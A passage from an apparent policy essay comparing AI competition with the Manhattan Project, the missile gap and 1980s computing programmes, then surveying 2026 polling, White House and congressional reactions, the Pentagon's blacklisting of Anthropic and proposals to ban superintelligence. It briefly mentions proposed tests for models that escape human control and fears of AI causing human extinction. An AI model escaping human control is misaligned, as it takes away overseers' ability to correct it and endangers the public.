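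There is much less evidence that the Manhattan Project provoked anyone while it was under way. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found hardly any published research on whether its secrecy had worked against Germany. Some information did get out. In August 1944 a German physics magazine printed a report that American scientists were working on a uranium bomb. By then Germany had little chance of catching up, even if its leaders had believed the report.

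The Soviet leaders knew far more, because they had spies inside the project. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which draws on research by the historian David Holloway, Stalin and his colleagues saw no urgent need to speed up their own work, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. One reason may be that Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, did not trust what his spies told him. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

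The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly three years earlier than American experts had predicted, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given to Moscow. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The United States learned of the test from a long-range detection system that had been ready only just in time (Holloway 1996).

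The Manhattan Project helped start an arms race, though Stalin reacted much more to the finished weapon than to the project. This weakens the claim that a large AI programme would alarm a rival simply by existing. A visible success can spur rivals whether or not a government is behind it, as OpenAI's o1 did.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles and proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters.

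The alarm peaked in the summer of 1958. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

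He was bluffing, as the Soviets had decided in 1958 not to build a large ICBM force. Eisenhower doubted the more alarming forecasts, partly because American spy planes had not found the missiles, but he could not explain this to the public without revealing the flights. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap.

In 1961 better intelligence ended the argument inside the government. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, later wrote that the new estimate was that the Soviets had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. He concluded that the Soviet leaders probably weren't trying to conquer the world as Hitler had. If they had been planning a surprise attack, he reasoned, they would have built missiles quickly while they had the chance.

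American analysts had made a similar mistake in the mid-1950s, when they expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The United States built up its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had about 30 of the new M-4 bombers that had caused much of the worry.

The missile gap is better evidence than the atomic bomb that a big programme provokes rivals. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, publicly revealed that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for his lack of long-range ones. By the mid-1960s the Soviets were building ICBMs in large numbers, but it is hard to tell how much they were responding to the American missiles and how much to their humiliating retreat from Cuba.

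The build-up also continued after American officials learned in 1961 that they were ahead of the Soviet Union, not behind as they had believed. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titans. Some of this made military sense, since Minutemen in underground silos were harder to destroy than bombers on a runway, but nobody could still justify the number by pointing to a Soviet lead.

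It is less clear how much the alarm sped up the technology. The Pentagon had made ICBMs a high priority before Sputnik, and the programme that produced the first successful American full-range test, in November 1958, was already under way by then. The panic probably affected how many missiles the country built, and how soon, more than whether it built them. One estimate is that it brought the American build-up forward by about five years, assuming the United States would otherwise have waited for the Soviets to start theirs.

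The United States could correct its mistake because missiles at a launch site show up in photographs. AI is harder to count, so a government that wrongly believed in an "AGI gap" might take longer to find out.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments have competed over AI before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would use many processors at once, reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. It cost roughly $400 million. Japanese companies were already beating American ones in cars and memory chips, so the plan caused a lot of alarm. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum co-wrote a book warning that Japan could dominate computing.

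The same year, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* says the initiative had a budget of about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 and pursued what people would now call AGI. Britain and the European Community started computing programmes at around the same time.

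Japan's project therefore prompted rivals to respond, although DARPA's managers already wanted to support this research and the Japanese threat made it easier to persuade Congress to fund it. No long contest followed in which each side kept raising its spending because the other had, and one round of responses hardly meets the definition of an arms race.

Neither programme built the thinking machines it had promised. Cheap general-purpose chips improved so quickly that Japan's specialised hardware lost its advantage, and programs that reasoned from hand-written rules failed outside narrow tasks. Levin and Maas believe DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would require and wrongly thought it was close.

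They explain such failures with the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 physicists could list the parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives to compress the bomb's core, and assign each to a different team. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway". Before a field reaches it, more money does little to speed up progress.

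Strategic Computing spent about $1 billion without reaching its main goal, although it funded useful research on computer vision, speech recognition and parallel computing. This is good evidence that a large government project does not always advance a technology.

Both programmes also ended, with Japan winding down the Fifth Generation project after about a decade and DARPA moving on to a broader effort in high-performance computing. The absence of a war and the disappointing results probably helped. Officials find it much easier to close a failing project than one that seems a year from success, so the 1980s programmes are weak evidence that they would close an AGI project that was going well.

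### Would rivals have built it anyway?

One reply to the case against the Manhattan Project is that someone would have built the bomb anyway. Physicists in several countries understood that fission might lead to one. According to a review of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists were speculating about chain reactions in uranium before the American project existed, and two of them, Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated the same year that a bomb was feasible. If the United States had held back, it might eventually have faced a Soviet bomb without one of its own.

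Countries would probably have developed nuclear weapons without the Manhattan Project, but it might have taken them longer. Few governments would have spent 0.4 percent of GDP on an unproven weapon in peacetime, and the Soviet Union would have had no American design to copy. Some people guess that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade.

Nobody can test that number, but a shorter delay could have mattered too. If both countries had built the bomb five years later, the United States would have had it in 1950, with no world war in which to use it. The Soviet Union would have had it in 1954, after Stalin's death, when agreement on international control might have been easier to reach than in the 1940s. A delay could also have ended badly, with Stalin getting the only bomb. People who say the technology was inevitable tend to overlook timing, which is most of what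 a government can influence.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) uses a history of the nuclear bomb to examine why scientists kept working on something they knew could destroy civilisation. He finds that their reasons resemble those AI developers give today, and concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone is extremely likely to build it.

The argument for a government AI project does resemble the argument for building the atomic bomb in the 1940s, but one of the strongest reasons given then was a belief about Germany that turned out to be false. That is a poor reason to conclude that people must always act on such beliefs. A government that suspects it is in a race can spend money on intelligence to find out, which costs little compared with a project of this size.

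### How far the comparison with AI holds

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the nuclear analogy has become the dominant one for AI and is pushing policy in the wrong direction. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) points to the commission's recommendation and to a speech in which Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She says three parts of the analogy have received too little scrutiny: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and who is in command. She argues that a closer look at them shows the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

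She finds the comparison partly useful for thinking about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. But a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it on a large scale. Governments have also never had to decide whether to release a nuclear weapon to the public.

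Historical comparisons can also be too comforting. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, observes that people turn to stories whose endings they know. The nuclear arms race was frightening, but the world survived it and "the West won", so a new Manhattan Project sounds likely to turn out all right, even though nobody yet knows what will happen with AI.

Who pays is the most important difference between the atomic bomb project and AI when judging the claim that a government project would speed AI up. In 1942 no American company was going to build uranium plants with its own money, so the government's decision largely settled whether the country would have a bomb. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main developers, inventions and investments in AI are private. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a Chinese-language column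 in Caixin, Tooze traces the technology to the commercial world of search engines and advertising algorithms.

Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that a crash project would need roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought only a few rich states could afford. They also reasoned that if AGI had been close enough for a crash project to reach, big technology companies would have been investing far more. Companies are now investing far more. Ten times Anthropic's commitments alone, spread over a decade, would be about $900 billion a year, or 3 percent of US GDP, which is seven times the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. A government would therefore have to spend an extraordinary amount to speed up AI as much as the Manhattan Project sped up the bomb. It might still help in other ways, by finding electricity or pooling the companies' chips.

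Developers also sell their AI to the public, which gives them a reason to spread it and makes their progress hard to hide. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, this makes AI models harder to contain than weapons. Even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas most improvements in AI make a country somewhat stronger. If that remains true, coming second in AI is much less terrible than having no bomb in 1945. That would change if superintelligence gave its first owner the kind of dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

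CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* explains that AI developers work with known mathematics and model designs and compete by refining them and getting more chips. AI therefore doesn't depend on one great secret. Secrets mattered more for the atomic bomb, but they were not enough to build one. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows that about $1.2 billion of the project's $2 billion went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants enriched uranium. The spy Klaus Fuchs could hand over a design, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and factories. A rival that stole an AI model's weights could skip most of the equivalent work.

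The Manhattan Project complicates the argument that only a national project could protect model weights. It had guarded sites, cleared staff and its own counter-intelligence network, but Soviet spies still got the bomb design. A similar leak from an AGI project would save a rival much more than a year or two. The government could still protect the weights better than a start-up, but gathering the best models in one place would also give foreign spies a single target.

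*China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) draws a different lesson from the 1940s. It argues that talent and steady research funding mattered most, and that China now provides them while the United States risks forgetting how. A government could follow that advice without a secret compound or a crash deadline, and would be much less likely to frighten anyone.

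How a government describes a programme may frighten rivals more than the programme's contents. The order creating the Genesis Mission called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* asks why Trump did not compare it to the Apollo programme or the Human Genome Project. Apollo reached about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project and was also a contest with a rival, but it produced a Moon landing rather than a weapon. By comparing the mission to the Manhattan Project, the White House gave Beijing a reason to suspect a race for a decisive weapon, even though it was funding research on fusion and the electricity grid.

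## Public and political responses to the leaders of AI companies

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 3 percent had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had "not so much", and 45 percent had none. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in a November Pew Research Center survey, only 33 percent of adults had confidence in technology leaders in general to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about.

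The most detailed poll on individual leaders covers only young people. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab gave 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 the names of nine people in the AI industry, and asked whether they trusted each one to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives the results as shares who trust each leader:

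| Leader | Trust |
| --- | --- |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel, Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | 19% |

News reports give slightly different figures for young people's distrust of AI CEOs. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* puts distrust of Amodei at 75 percent, while TechSpot's figure implies 76 percent, probably because of rounding. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* also gives about 75 percent for Altman. This looks like an error, because *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports 69 percent, which fits TechSpot's figure exactly.

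Where the poll gives exact figures for both trust and distrust in a leader, they add up to 100 percent, which suggests that people could not answer "don't know". If so, someone who had never heard of Amodei still had to choose, and may well have chosen distrust. So the poll can't show that young people mind Amodei's warnings about AI more than Musk's behaviour, though it does show that the warnings have not made them trust Amodei.

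### Slowing down and racing China

People who distrust the leaders of AI companies do not necessarily want slower AI. Someone might think Musk is reckless and still want better chatbots as soon as possible. But when the Associated Press and the research centre NORC questioned 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought it was too fast.

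Support for a complete stop depends on what other options the poll offers. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until developers prove that it is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, only 30 percent of people said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent said they should slow down. Many people who support a pause when a pollster suggests one would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

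Several pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution against competition with China, and most respondents usually choose caution. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). That question made caution easy to choose, because few people will say they are against being careful. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters faced a harder choice in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

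Most Americans say US leadership in AI is important when pollsters ask about it alone. In June 2026 Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, and 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over considered it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of people under 30.

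In the same survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Specialists such as Kyle Chan think the reverse. The mistake is common abroad too. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which people in important US-allied countries increasingly named China as the leader.

In the late 1950s, the belief that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in missiles helped produce a large build-up. Many Americans now believe their country is behind China in AI, but most still want to slow down. The public's fear of China therefore can't explain Washington's policy by itself. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

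These preferences have had little effect so far, partly because voters don't know whom to reward. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, Ortutay and Sanders report. Polls also can't measure how much people would give up for slower AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and they may still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration.

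### Power in a few hands

A common complaint is that a few people whom nobody elected are making decisions for everyone. Rebecca Gibbons, for example, compares the head of an AI company to a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone. But presidents are more accountable to the public, because they have to win elections and Congress can remove them for abusing the office. The head of a company answers to a board and shareholders, and that check failed at OpenAI in 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days.

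In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that "no one person should be trusted here" and pointed out that the board could fire him. In November the board fired him, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications". Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The comparison is unfair to the companies in another way. Officers who receive a launch order have minutes to carry it out, but a new AI model takes months to build, and the hundreds of people working on it can object, resign or talk to journalists. Unlike a launched missile, a model can also be withdrawn if the company keeps it on its own servers.

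The risk also depends on how many people can decide to release a model. Suppose five company heads can each release a dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Replacing the worst of the five would help less than a rule that binds them all. But a single authority with the power to approve every release would concentrate control further, which some of Amodei's critics accuse him of wanting.

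Amodei accepts much of the complaint about unelected power. When CBS asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." According to Fortune (2026), he acknowledged in February 2026 that a private company could not go on deciding how the military may use AI, and said Congress ultimately had to set the limits. In June he called for mandatory tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

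The investor Gavin Baker made a more personal accusation in August on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had remarked that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". According to Fortune (2026), he took this as evidence of a plan for Anthropic and the US government alone to decide who could use the most powerful AI. The secondhand remark is weak evidence of what Amodei wants. The more serious worry behind the accusation is that a company that can afford expensive tests may gain from a law that requires them, because smaller competitors can't pay for them.

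Amodei replied in a long post on X on 15 August. Ma (2026) reports that he denied responsibility for the public's sense of doom about AI but admitted that there was a problem with trust. ZURB, a design company, quotes him as calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and saying that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". That explanation concerns what AI does for people, so it doesn't address Baker's objection, which would remain even if AI cured several diseases.

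### Trump and the call to slow down

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and President Trump rejected it the next day. Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not name any. He also said that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

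On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that all AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports that he also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and claimed he already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". In another post, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, writes that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

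Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Industry leaders have asked for regulation before. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and smaller rivals complained that the law would protect Philip Morris's market share. Trump is right to ask about motives, but the law also restricted Philip Morris along with other cigarette companies, so a self-interested request for regulation can still lead to real limits.

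If the president is the only guardrail, he has the kind of personal control over AI that Gibbons describes for nuclear weapons. Voters can hold a president responsible, which they can't do with Amodei, but only every four years, and the next president may be neither strong nor smart. Most Americans do not seem reassured by Trump, since 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI in the Associated Press poll two weeks later.

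Sacks, who by then co-chaired a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that Amodei and the others set the pace themselves, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He has a point, because no law forces Anthropic or OpenAI to train a larger model. But no company wants to stop alone, and stopping together could break competition law, so the companies may need the government's permission to do what Sacks proposed.

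In Congress, Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders, but he warned against losing the American edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow AI development. Superville and Tang report that neither proposed specific measures. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as too divided to act and doubts that it will pass major safety legislation before a serious incident occurs.

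Other governments did not support a slowdown either. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called a slowdown an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and remained opposed to a slowdown, according to *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026). The companies signed their one-page accord at the White House two days later.

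Trump's refusal is direct evidence for the last step of the arms-race argument. Several of the people best placed to slow AI down asked for help doing so, and the president refused because of China. But he also gave another reason, calling AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Someone who believes that might reject a slowdown even if China had no AI companies.

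### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Trump administration opposes most AI regulation, but it has been willing to use its power against an individual company. Its dispute with Anthropic began over the company's limits on military use of its model Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune reported in February that Amodei said he was "not categorically against" such weapons but thought AI was not yet reliable enough for them.

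At the end of that month, hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day and said it contained similar limits. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

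In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get US approval before any foreign national used its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. China Daily (2026) called this the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations so far. Trump said in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" in response and that he did not consider it a threat to national security, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Asked about shutting the company down, he said, "I would, but I'm not sure I have to do that."

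Anthropic had challenged the blacklisting in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in northern California, struck it down. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not order other federal agencies to drop the company or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

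Even then, administration officials disagreed about the blacklist. In early September, comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cast doubt on it, and a senior Pentagon official then reaffirmed it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the ban on military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic therefore remains blacklisted at the Pentagon, but it is less clear whether the ruling affects the wider measures that Lin blocked.

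The dispute has moved some control over AI from Anthropic to the state, but it has not slowed development. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what Claude could do, and it punished Anthropic for having them. This made caution riskier for every other company that sells to the government. The Commerce Department's order could slow the spread of the best models abroad, but Anthropic remained free to train better ones.

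The episode also suggests that governments have some power over AI companies. Officials restricted Anthropic's customers within days, without a new law. If they can do that over a disagreement about surveillance, or a fear that foreigners will misuse a model, they could probably do something similar when a model fails a safety test. The administration does not, however, want to slow the companies down.

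### Calls to nationalise the companies

Some critics want the state to take over the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2 November 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and wants the American left to get comfortable with taking industries away from them. He would have the government use the Defense Production Act, which some plans for a single national project also rely on.

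Ackerman bases much of his case on AI developers' own statements. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had written that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. Ackerman asks why anyone would keep building such a thing. He also thinks the warnings may be hype to attract investors. He argues that outsiders can't tell which it is, and that a company that is either building technology that could cause human extinction or committing fraud should not be in charge. Executives who warn of catastrophe to win support for regulation are therefore also giving people a reason to take their companies away.

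Ackerman's attack on Anthropic's proposed legislation is less fair. He says the company's draft bill would let regulators block a model's release if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, but a threshold for emergency powers does not by itself make smaller harms legal. Congress could still reasonably decide that the threshold is too high.

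The US government would face serious legal obstacles if it seized the companies without payment. The Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and Anthropic alone was worth more than $900 billion in June 2026. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Defense Production Act originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953, and the remaining powers give the government much less control than ownership would.

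Nationalisation would move control to the state, but whether it would slow AI down depends on the government's aims. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a government project meant to beat China, while Ackerman wants to protect jobs and freedom against the technology's owners. Both approaches would put the models under the executive branch, which in 2026 would mean under a president who rejects a slowdown. Nationalisation could improve safety if Congress also limited training and gave an independent body the power to enforce the limits, but Congress could impose the same limits on private companies.

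There is more evidence of public support for regulating the companies than for owning them. In the CNBC poll, 40 percent of young adults wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36 percent preferred an independent expert body, and 8 percent wanted no regulation. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations as decision-makers on advanced AI, and ranked the companies developing it fourth.

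### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it, as did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

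The ban proposed in the 2025 statement went further than the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Musk signed that letter and founded xAI the same year. No major developer paused. The 2025 statement had no immediate effect on the companies either, since it was not binding and included no plan for enforcing a ban. Its conditions are also open to interpretation. If nine in ten researchers thought superintelligence was safe but Hinton did not, people would disagree about whether that counted as broad agreement.

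The statement may have mattered more by making a ban something politicians could propose. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged Congress to act (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

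The title of an article in a libertarian magazine states the main objection to the bill: *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). This problem is hard to avoid because a law that bans only finished superintelligence would take effect after someone had built it. The bill therefore has to name earlier warning signs, and some of today's models may already show them. With a broad list of traits, Congress would be banning products that millions of people use, while a narrow list could let a developer get close to superintelligence without breaking the law.

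In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, and it is the process most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. But this ban would also need to define what it prohibits, because AI already writes much of the code at leading developers, and a researcher who asks a model to find a bug in a training program is using AI to improve AI. Lawmakers could limit how much of the work may happen without human approval, though inspectors would then need access to the companies' internal records.

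The Sanders-Casar bill would slow development more than any other political response if it passed. It would also move a good deal of control to the state, through the new department. Opponents can argue that it would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free. The American lead in compute weakens this objection, as does how much Chinese developers learn from American models. But that lead would shrink during a ban, so the bill's supporters would eventually need an agreement with China.

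### Elections, data centres and protest

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while a fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman has more than $100 million. Both sums are small compared with what the companies spend on chips, but either is large enough to make a difference in a congressional race, so a candidate with no strong views on AI might reasonably avoid the subject.

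Data centres are a harder issue for candidates to avoid. People in both parties complain that they take farmland and water and raise electricity bills. Superville and Tang report that many communities are trying to block data centres, and that both Republicans and Democrats are distancing themselves from the projects while Trump continues to support them. In the CNBC poll, 60 percent of young adults wanted construction to slow.

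This local opposition may slow AI more than a petition about superintelligence would, although many of the opponents are concerned about their water supply. Companies can ignore a petition, but they can't easily train large models without land, electricity and building permits. They can still build elsewhere. The federal government is offering them its own sites, and Google plans to invest €13 billion in four data-centre sites in Finland. Trump blamed American permitting for the Finnish investment but cited no statement from Google. If he is right, local opposition has moved some construction abroad without reducing the total.

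Protests against the companies themselves have been much smaller. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, but neither company stopped its work. A photograph in the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Evidently, most people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast have not joined a campaign about it.

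Employees have more leverage, because the companies compete for a small number of researchers. Ackerman reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wants international rules and hopes that Chinese developers will agree to slow down alongside American ones. One researcher is easy to replace, but OpenAI's staff forced the return of its chief executive in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once.

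In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise. Five months later it signed one of the Pentagon's new AI contracts.

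## What past arms agreements show about stopping a race

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons bound only Google, so the Pentagon could hire other companies. States that don't want to limit a weapon alone sometimes agree to do so together, but this is rare. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. It notes that agreements need trust, which is hardest to find in an intense rivalry, and concludes that for a limit to work, states must both want it and be able to carry it out. How much they want it depends mostly on how useful the weapon is. Carrying it out is easier with clear rules, few countries and some way to see what the others are doing.

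### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added mandatory inspections and sanctions to an earlier American draft. He also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing those sanctions.

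Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, each one only after the matching controls were working, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb first and destroy all existing ones within six months of the ban taking effect, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*.

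Each plan's order of steps favoured the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to build more after giving them up. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, adds that the United States was rapidly demobilizing and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe.

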